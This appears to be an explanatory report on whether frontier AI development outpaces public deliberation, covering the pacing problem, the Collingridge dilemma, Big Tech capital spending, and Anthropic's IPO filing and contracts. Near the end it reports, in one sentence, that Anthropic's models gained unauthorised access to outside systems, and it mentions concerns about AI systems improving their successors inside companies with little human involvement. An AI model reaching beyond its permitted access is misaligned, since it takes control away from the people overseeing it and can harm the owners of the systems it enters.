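# Investment in Frontier AI and Whether Development Outpaces Public Deliberation

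## What it means for development to outpace deliberation

Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the most capable AI systems. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports that within four years these systems went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. It contrasts this speed with that of the US Congress, which can take several years to act. A bill drafted with one generation of models in mind may become law after developers have moved on to a later one. Many people, including the heads of leading AI laboratories, conclude that development is outpacing deliberation, meaning that the technology moves faster than societies can decide what to do about it.

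### Where a decision can fall

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A model at the frontier today will be ordinary before long. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which is the chips and chip time that companies use to train models, experiment on them and serve them to customers.

During training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing has to act before or during training, before anyone can test the finished model. After training, the developer's staff may use the model internally to write code or run experiments before outsiders know much about it. Most of the effects that a legislature would notice begin with public release, when customers start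 using the model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

Internal use matters most to people who worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human involvement. That process could run inside a company for some time, and a law that covered only public release would not apply to it. Amodei wants outside testers to examine powerful models for four dangers, including automated AI research.

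Proposals to intervene differ in what they would control. Pacing means deliberately controlling when developers build AI systems above a given capability, without necessarily stopping them. A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving frontier models. Under staged release, a developer gives a model to wider and wider groups, leaving time between steps to observe its effects. Conditional release requires a stated test, audit or approval before training, internal use or release, so it can apply well before the public sees a model.

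### What deliberation needs, and why it is slow

Deliberation means weighing reasons and evidence before a collective decision. Citizens, legislatures, courts and agencies can all deliberate, but they need information to do it. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland argues that lawmakers and judges apply principles to facts, so those who misunderstand a technology will apply even a sound principle badly. Getting the facts is harder than usual with frontier AI, because the company that trained a model is the first to have many of them, such as how the model behaved in testing.

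Deliberation also takes time. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter of the same book, the legal scholar Gary Marchant quotes a RAND Corporation analyst on the difficult choice that fast-moving technology creates for governments. They can respond faster and risk ill-considered action, or keep to their usual pace and become less relevant.

Inclusion and power are harder to secure. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling review work on "responsible innovation", whose proponents ask researchers and companies to anticipate effects, listen to a wide range of people, reflect on their own purposes and respond to what they learn, including by changing the direction and pace of the work. Critics object that these exercises have stayed marginal, while the key commitments are made elsewhere and often earlier. A well-run public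 meeting would fail this test if nobody with authority could act on its result. David Collingridge, the British scholar whose work they also review, wanted groups with different interests to share power, each holding a veto. This standard is demanding, and he never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

Some of the slowness is there for good reason. Courts follow precedent so that people can predict how judges will treat them, and legislatures can do great damage if they act in haste. Marchant, who wants law to move faster, also describes cases where it can act too early. In the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, judges and juries had to rule on safety before researchers had produced adequate data. In 2011 he also thought rules for nanotechnology would be premature, because nobody could yet define the field well or say where it was going, and early rules can lock in an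 inferior technical choice. The law professor Joshua Fairfield argues that law can keep up, and that lawyers and judges often have to wait years for a technology to mature before they regulate it. But he warns that the disconnect between democracy and technology will grow unless people begin overhauling the law now.

On this view, delay is worthwhile when people learn something during it and can still act on what they learn. A legislature that waits three years without gathering evidence gains nothing from the delay.

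### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that a technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant divides the problem into two parts: legislators write many laws as if conditions will not change, and the institutions that could update those laws have become slower. Congress often takes up a subject only after a crisis and may not return to it for decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule. Litigation is also slow. In the Microsoft antitrust case of 2001, a US appeals court was judging conduct that was six years old, in an industry whose products had since changed.

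His most instructive case is the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators at the time thought carcinogens were rare. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of a potential carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly held that only Congress could change the law. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing the clause. The outdated law was too strict, whereas people usually invoke the pacing problem to argue that a technology has too few rules.

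Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) quotes Larry Downes, a writer on business and technology, making the same point: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." In his 2015 essay *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*, Downes gives the example of Amazon's delivery drones. The US aviation regulator took nearly a year to let the company test them, and by then Amazon had moved on to newer designs. Downes blames old rules and the established firms that use them to keep out competitors, and he wants less regulation. Marchant sees much the same gap but wants better regulation, with expiry dates, periodic reviews and faster rulemaking.

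To argue for a general gap, Marchant measures technology with growth rates but law mostly with cases and expert opinion, and he calls some of the cases anecdotal. Scholars still dispute how much agency rulemaking has slowed. The growth rates vary widely. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years or so for decades, while patent applications worldwide grew by 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, a rate that would double them in about 15 years. The pacing problem may therefore be severe for one technology and mild for another, so the claim that it applies to frontier AI needs evidence specific to frontier AI.

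Marchant sees two basic remedies, slowing the science and improving the law's capacity to adapt. He sets the first aside because history suggests it is highly unlikely for technologies with large economic, psychological or military value. Frontier AI has all three kinds of value, so advocates of pacing or a pause are arguing for the remedy he thought less realistic. Marchant does describe one proposal to slow research, a four-year moratorium on cloning for medical research that the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended in 2002 instead of a permanent ban. The expiry date was meant to force legislators to reconsider the question.

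### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Genus and Stirling quote him, people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A faster legislature would not escape this dilemma, because it could pass an AI law quickly and still not know what the law should contain.

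Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments began to clean them up, and by then a large industry and its customers had reasons to resist. Control still caught up, according to Parson, who reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Advocates of stricter rules often failed in their first one or two attempts, but winning became easier as traffic grew and engineers showed that cleaner engines were affordable. Parson adds that this success depends on nature not collapsing suddenly or irreversibly before the rules take effect.

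Parson also disputes the example Collingridge thought strongest, civilian nuclear power. Its safety record has been far better than people feared in the 1970s, even including Chernobyl, partly because a small number of technically competent organisations run the plants and build layers of protection into them. Frontier AI also has few developers, but its capabilities look more like those in the cases Parson finds hardest to manage, where they are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses for a regulator to examine.

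Amodei describes the early half of the dilemma from inside a company. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might itself act dangerously, but could not say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. The company therefore backed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, and only later called for binding rules. Waiting for better evidence was reasonable given how little the company knew. But during those years AI was also becoming a major commercial technology, which leads to the later half of the dilemma.

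Investment bears on that later half because, as Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge found that technologies are hard to correct when they have long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Large AI data centres fit much of that description. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the high forecast then looks correct. AI investors could fall into the same circle. Models are more flexible, since a developer can retrain or withdraw one, so any entrenchment may lie more in buildings, contracts and customers' habits than in a particular model.

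### Three claims inside one

People who say that AI development outpaces deliberation may mean that AI is deployed before laws cover it, that the public has no say before choices become irreversible, or that safety checks lag behind capabilities. One can be true without another. For example, a company could test its models thoroughly in a country without any AI law, and a government could quickly pass an emergency law without consulting the public.

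The claim that law comes too late gains support if a system was in wide use before any binding rule covered it, and more if a rule would have prevented harm that people suffered in the meantime. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, whom Marchant cites, lists other signs: uncertainty about how existing law applies, old rules that restrict a new technology too much or too little, and rules that the technology has made obsolete. Slow technical standards can add to the delay. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records a complaint by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to write. The claim loses support if general law, such as the law on negligence or fraud, already covered the conduct, or if new rules came late but before serious damage. Lateness alone is weak evidence because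 lawmakers may have waited on purpose.

Whether the public has a say in AI development is a question about power, so a quick legislature would not settle it. Strong evidence that the public lacks a say would be a commitment that is very hard to undo, such as the publication of a powerful model's weights, made before any public body had considered it. Consultations that open after the real decision are also evidence. Cases in which citizens objected and a company or government changed course while that was still practical would be evidence against the claim. Collingridge's notion of control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, is useful here because some decisions are harder to reverse than others. Some people think voters have their say through elected representatives, while others want citizens to take part directly, and no evidence will settle that disagreement.

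People also disagree about when the public should have that say. In response to the view that law can leave research mostly alone until it nears application, Askland argues that outsiders who become familiar with a technology early can influence its design while it is still easy to change. Once other systems depend on the technology, he adds, it may be impossible to switch even to an obviously better alternative.

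The claim about safety checks is a technical one. In discussions summarised in 2025 by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that capabilities were growing exponentially or faster while progress in controlling AI was "linear at best". This was a judgement, and he gave no common scale for comparing the two. The claim would have firmer support if models showed a dangerous ability before anyone had a test for it, or passed the available tests and then caused the harm those tests were meant to rule out. Evidence against it would include tests that gave reliable warning before a dangerous ability appeared, or a safety record like that of civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined over decades. The existence of a test is weak evidence either way, because the people who set it can be wrong. Genus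 and Stirling note that in the 1930s the findings of the leading authority on lead in the environment came to determine the accepted limit for safe exposure, and that this limit was a mistake.

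## Company accounts: how much money has been committed

Collingridge thought that high capital costs and specialised infrastructure make a technology hard to correct, and frontier AI now has both. Four American companies spend by far the most: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram). All four are publicly traded and must publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders can check much of what they spend.

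### Capital spending since 2024

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also obtain servers through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, since the company gets the equipment at once and pays for it over its useful life. Platformonomics, a blog that has tracked these accounts for ten years, counts both in its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, as does the table below for 2024 and 2025. The 2026 column gives guidance, which is what the companies have told investors they expect to spend. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled these figures in *Follow the CAPEX* at the end of October.

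| Company | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 guidance ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.9 | 134.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | about 52.6 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 75.6 | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

The companies' own results support these numbers. Amazon reported $131.8 billion of purchases and $2.9 billion of new finance leases for 2025, and Meta (2026) reported the same $72.2 billion. The 2024 numbers for Alphabet and Microsoft follow from the growth rates in the Platformonomics retrospective. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, but its numbers here are for calendar years.

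Spending rose by 66% in 2025, and the guidance implies a further rise of roughly 75% in 2026. By the end of September, the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion, most of the total forecast for 2026. That is about a quarter of their combined capex since 2001, which now exceeds $2 trillion.

The four companies' combined guidance rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $695–725 billion in April and $720–740 billion in October. Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range from $115 billion to $135 billion. Alphabet began the year at $175–185 billion and moved to $195–205 billion in July (S&P Global, 2026). The combined totals slightly overstate the rise, because Microsoft gave no forecast for calendar 2026 in January and Fitzgerald used an estimate of $140 billion for it. Together, the other three companies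 raised their guidance by about $55 billion, measured at the middle of each range.

Microsoft has since moved the other way, lowering its guidance from $190 billion in April to $170 billion in October. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* quotes a company executive who attributed the latest shortfall to late deliveries from outside suppliers and said the underlying plans had not changed. Guidance can also change because managers change their minds. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, abandoned leases and told investors that capex growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later.

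Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. One analyst, Fitzgerald, thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely that year unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market. Reaching that total would take growth of 35–39%.

### Why published totals differ

Newspapers' and analysts' estimates of the same four companies' spending in 2025 range from about $360 billion to $416 billion. Nearly all of the gap comes from Microsoft. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*, using Bloomberg's data, gives Microsoft $65 billion for 2025, while Platformonomics gives $118 billion. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's corresponding figure for 2026, $105 billion, is for the financial year ending in June, so the $65 billion is probably for the year to June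 2025, before much of the build-up. It probably also excludes finance leases, which made up $29 billion of Microsoft's spending in calendar 2025.

A smaller difference arises because Amazon subtracts the money it gets from property sales and incentives. This lowers its 2025 spending to $128.3 billion and the four-company total to about $410 billion. The $128.3 billion figure is also a fairer baseline for Amazon's 2026 guidance of $220 billion, which leaves out finance leases.

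Each company defines capex in its own way on its earnings calls, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment that it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes the repayments it makes on its leases, and Alphabet counts only cash purchases. To compare them, Epoch AI built a common series from regulatory filings, adding the software company Oracle as a fifth company. It found that spending grew 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, a rate that doubles spending about every 15 months. The rate would probably be somewhat lower over a longer period, because the series starts near a low point, after Meta and Amazon's cloud business had both cut their spending in 2023.

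### The latest quarter

Between July and September 2026 the four companies spent $210 billion, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. Spending more than doubled at Amazon and Alphabet, and rose by 80% at Meta and about 30% at Microsoft.

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for new assets. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) compares it with purchases of property and equipment at five companies, again including Oracle. The companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, or about 116% of operating cash flow. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations, while the others drew on savings or raised money.

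Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It then borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares, whereas a year earlier it had been buying shares back. Part of the gap may not recur, since Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and put $3.2 billion into inventory, which it linked to sales of its AI chip systems. Without those two items, cash from its operations would have nearly covered its spending.

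Amazon's gap has lasted longer. Its operations generated $168.3 billion in the year to September, $42.4 billion less than it spent on property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). Across all four companies, the cash left after capital spending fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Until recently they could pay for AI out of their existing businesses, but three of them now depend partly on savings, lenders and shareholders, some of whom have become wary. All four are still profitable, and a company that borrows to build is not necessarily in trouble.

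### Commitments beyond this year

A commitment is a contractual promise of future spending, and most of it does not yet appear in capex. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started (discussed in Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Smaller obligations bring the total to $1.08 trillion, more than five times what Alphabet expects to spend on capex in 2026. Some of it falls due after 2031. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion of such commitments across the largest technology companies.

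Adding these totals to capex guidance would count many purchases twice, because a chip that Alphabet has ordered is a commitment now and becomes capex when it arrives. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as the video rights. Combining totals from several companies can count the same servers more than once. Amazon names Meta among the customers that recently signed new agreements with its cloud business. If Meta commits to renting computers from Amazon, and Amazon orders the servers to provide them, the combined total includes both commitments.

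A contract is firmer than guidance, but companies can sometimes get out of their plans for new capacity, as Microsoft did when it abandoned leases. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It would have to pay the data-centre bills only if the tenants failed to, so the whole sum can't be counted as future spending.

Under other arrangements, capex understates what a company is having built. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and it will rent them once they open. The other owners put up about $33 billion, which never counts as Meta's capex even though the projects are for Meta's use. The rent will appear later as a running cost. Platformonomics adds that Meta has guaranteed the other investors' returns on the Louisiana project in case it does not renew the lease.

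### Counting the same dollar twice

Cloud companies rent out computing power, and some of them also invest in the AI laboratories that rent it. Suppose one invests $10 billion in a laboratory. The laboratory spends the whole sum renting the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company uses that income to build more data centres. The laboratory can announce $10 billion of funding, while the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $10 billion of capex. Adding these figures gives $30 billion, but that total counts the same $10 billion three times. The revenue also looks like evidence of demand, even though the cloud company supplied the money.

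The Decoder describes a cycle, known as circular financing, in which technology companies invest billions in start-ups such as OpenAI, which spend the money on cloud services from their own investors. The higher cloud revenue then helps to justify the next round of building. This is legal, and the start-ups do get the computing power. The Decoder also says that other businesses and software developers are adding real demand, and that outsiders find it hard to distinguish this demand from the circular spending.

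Outsiders can measure one case of possibly circular demand in Alphabet's accounts. The company's backlog, meaning agreed sales not yet booked as revenue, is $567.7 billion. According to Rijo, $16.8 billion of this comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. That is about 3% of the backlog, too little to suggest that most of the demand is circular. But Crux AI is only one customer, and the share from all the customers Alphabet has invested in could be larger.

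Investments in laboratories also affect profits. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, which added a gain of $16.8 billion to its results for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from the same stake, and net income of $62.6 billion. Such gains mainly reflect a higher valuation of the laboratory. They provide no cash for data centres unless Amazon sells some of its stake, so they do little to close the gap between its spending and its cash flow.

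OpenAI does not yet make a profit, so it relies on investors to cover its costs. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Listed US companies must file quarterly reports, as Alphabet does, which should make it easier to see how much of a laboratory's income goes back to the cloud companies that own part of it.

### China and the public bodies that examine AI

Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, and compares this with $110 billion of private AI investment in the United States. The American figure must be narrower than the capex in the table, since the four companies alone spent more than twice as much in 2024. Comparing China's $98 billion with the four companies' $416 billion would be no better, because that total includes warehouses and data centres outside the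 United States. The figures do support Chatham House's broader judgement that the US outspends China and that the two together outspend everyone else.

Governments have given far less to the bodies that oversee the technology. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million over two years to its new AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies' capital spending averaged about $2.3 billion a day, so it matched the British sum in about an hour and a half and the EU sum in about half a day.

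The contrast is striking, but it is a poor guide to how much oversight would be enough, because an inspector does not need to spend as much as a builder. Chatham House has more direct evidence that public bodies lack what they need. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently and cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies. They rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. More money would help with computers and salaries, but only new law would let an agency force a company to hand over its test results.

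### Comparison with earlier booms

Day and Bang, writing for Bloomberg in February 2026, found no parallel for this spending in the present century. The precedents they cited were the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s and perhaps the American railways of the 19th century and the interstate highways after the Second World War. For comparison, they reported that 21 companies, including the largest US-based carmakers, railways, defence contractors and wireless carriers, expected to spend a combined $180 billion in 2026. The four technology companies now expect to spend about four times that.

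Booms from different periods are usually compared as a share of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so $730 billion is somewhat more than 2%. This overstates the boom's weight in the American economy, because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips are imported. The railway figure is even rougher, because historians have to reconstruct 19th-century GDP.

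AI spending also buys shorter-lived assets than railway spending did. Railway tunnels and embankments could stay in use for a century, even where the first investors lost everything. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the companies stopped buying chips, much of today's computing capacity would be worn out or obsolete within a decade. In that respect the AI build-out is easier to reverse than a railway, although the buildings and long contracts would remain.

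### What the accounts leave out

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this money is for AI. Epoch AI notes that the companies link the growth in their capital spending to AI but do not publish the exact share. Amazon comes closest to doing so because it reports its cloud business separately. That business accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in 2025, and most of the rest went to retail. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company's 2026 total also covers robots and satellites. Alphabet's spending serves its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers as well as its AI models.

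The share that goes on training frontier models is harder still to find, because companies can switch the same chips between training and other work. The share matters for any proposal to pause training, because the larger it is, the less of the companies' investment could keep earning money from existing models during a pause. The head of OpenAI has projected that future frontier models could need $100 billion of capital for each training run, according to Chatham House. One such run would use equipment worth about a seventh of the four companies' capex for 2026, but the projection doesn't show how much of their current investment goes on training.

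Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Part of Microsoft's latest spending reflects higher prices for memory and storage, so its capacity has grown less than its spending. Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive said the company had cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% per unit during 2025. At that rate, Alphabet could serve more than four times as much AI on the same budget at the end of the year as at the start.

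## Contracts, markets and lobbying: whether money makes slowing down harder

Heavy spending does not by itself prevent a company from slowing down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that in AI it does, because investors have bet on speed and nobody can take back what the companies have already built. The paper points to the size of Anthropic's computing contracts but gives no case in which a contract changed a decision about pace. To test the claim, we need to know who loses money when a company slows down and whether they can do anything about it. The answer also depends on what the company slows, since the people who lose money when it delays training a model are different from those who lose money when it halts work on a data centre.

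### Payments that fall due regardless

The best evidence on contracts comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dates from 26 October, and the company amended it a week later. By then it had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

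Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists each contract's terms. The table shows the five suppliers with the largest stated amounts, using the higher Google figure from the amended filing.

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161.2 | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Only on default |
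| Google | about 121.3 | To 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | To 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110 | To 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | To 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

Tom's Hardware estimates that these five deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so its revenue would have to grow by about half to match that cost. But more than a third of the yearly cost is for the SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can cancel. The other four deals would cost about $66 billion a year, roughly equal to Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

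Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

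The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, not to train a new model by a certain date. The pressure to move quickly comes from the need for sales. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges it needs to release more capable models to attract customers and increase its revenue. If its existing models kept selling well enough, it could pay the same bills without rushing to release new ones.

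Most of the bills are also years away. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that some payments are due as late as 2045. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, while Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Selling shares raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together these cover the year's commitments three times over, before any revenue. A delay of a few months would not ruin the company, though several years without growth might.

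A laboratory that wanted to keep the option of slowing down would also pay more for its chips than one that committed to a decade-long contract. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year contracts. Together with $2 billion of charges for a donation programme, this spending turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

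### Chips that lose value

An owner who leaves servers idle for six months wastes a twelfth of their usual six-year life, or a larger share if better chips make them obsolete early. This is a good reason to keep servers busy, but a weaker reason to train new models on them, because the owner can run existing models for customers instead.

A laboratory that rents its chips pays for their loss of value through the rent. Anthropic's Broadcom leases cost about $32 billion a year before interest when all are running. By the end of a five-year lease, the company will be paying for equipment several generations old.

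### An illustration: a six-month delay

Suppose a company sells $60 billion of AI services a year, owes $40 billion at 8.5% interest, and owns servers that cost $60 billion and last six years. The interest rate is close to what the blogger Zvi reports for Anthropic's junior debt in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. After paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, the company keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales, which is Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic. It plans to train a model that would add $2 billion a month to its sales, but decides to start six months late.

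A six-month delay costs the company $12 billion in sales, or about $7.9 billion after subtracting the expense of making those sales. Over the same six months, the company pays $1.7 billion in interest and its servers lose $5 billion in value, but it would have borne both costs without the delay.

The company can recover about $4 billion of this if it uses the waiting chips to sell an extra $1 billion a month of its existing services, which brings the total cost of the delay down to about $4 billion. But if rivals release new models in the meantime and take $1 billion a month of its existing sales, the cost returns to about $7.9 billion, and some of those customers may never come back. If every later model also arrives six months late, the losses continue.

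Debt and depreciation still affect whether the company can survive the loss. Here its existing sales bring in $19.8 billion over the six months, which covers the $6.7 billion of interest and depreciation and leaves the rest for salaries and research. A company with weaker sales or heavier debts might need its lenders' permission to wait.

### Share prices and investors

Investors value AI companies for their expected future profits. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others are due to receive. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying for a great deal of growth. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

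The Decoder argues that prices like these trap the big technology companies, because cutting AI spending would signal that they had lost confidence in future profits, and their shares would fall. But the same article notes that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost a combined $950 billion in market value in February 2026, after reporting strong results and plans to spend more.

Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers is further evidence against the trap. PYMNTS reports that 52% of the managers expected at least one hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres, to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the smallest share since May 2020. The managers who expected a cut did not necessarily want one, and some of the 84% who did not call for more spending may have wanted it to stay level. The questions also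 concerned construction budgets, so a manager could want fewer data centres and still want new models as soon as possible. Even so, it is hard to argue that investors as a group were demanding more spending.

Customers were more enthusiastic. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% expected to increase them. A cloud company that stopped building might please some shareholders but turn away these customers.

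Even unhappy shareholders may have little power. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust of people with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that ordinary shareholders can never outvote the founders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, American law also requires its directors to balance shareholders' money against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which gives them room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

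On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not bend to business pressure. Keeping that promise could lower the share price, which would make raising money more expensive and leave employees who own shares poorer. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not adopt most pacing measures unless the whole industry does.

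### Household wealth and campaign money

Savers could also resist a slowdown. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If that third covers shares of every kind, the AI-linked part is about 13% of wealth. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that AI companies produced nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, during 2026. A law that slowed AI could therefore shrink many people's pensions, which might lead politicians to avoid it. This is plausible, but neither article names a politician who opposed a law on these grounds. Savers would also lose money if an AI accident or a collapse in demand brought the shares down.

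Campaign spending is a more direct way to influence the law. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But some of the industry's money supports stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Even people at the same company can push for different policies. While Brockman backs Leading the Future, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials.

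Money did not obviously buy results in the midterm elections of November 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups focused on safety did well. But election results are an incomplete test of money's influence, because they don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent. Private lobbying is even harder to measure.

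### What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

About 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, including some about the pace of development. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. In the amended version, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

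Anthropic also tells investors that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position. Safeguards had already caused delays on a small scale. The company postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, and it suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

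Enforcing its own rules also costs Anthropic money. It estimates that 5–7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its sales.

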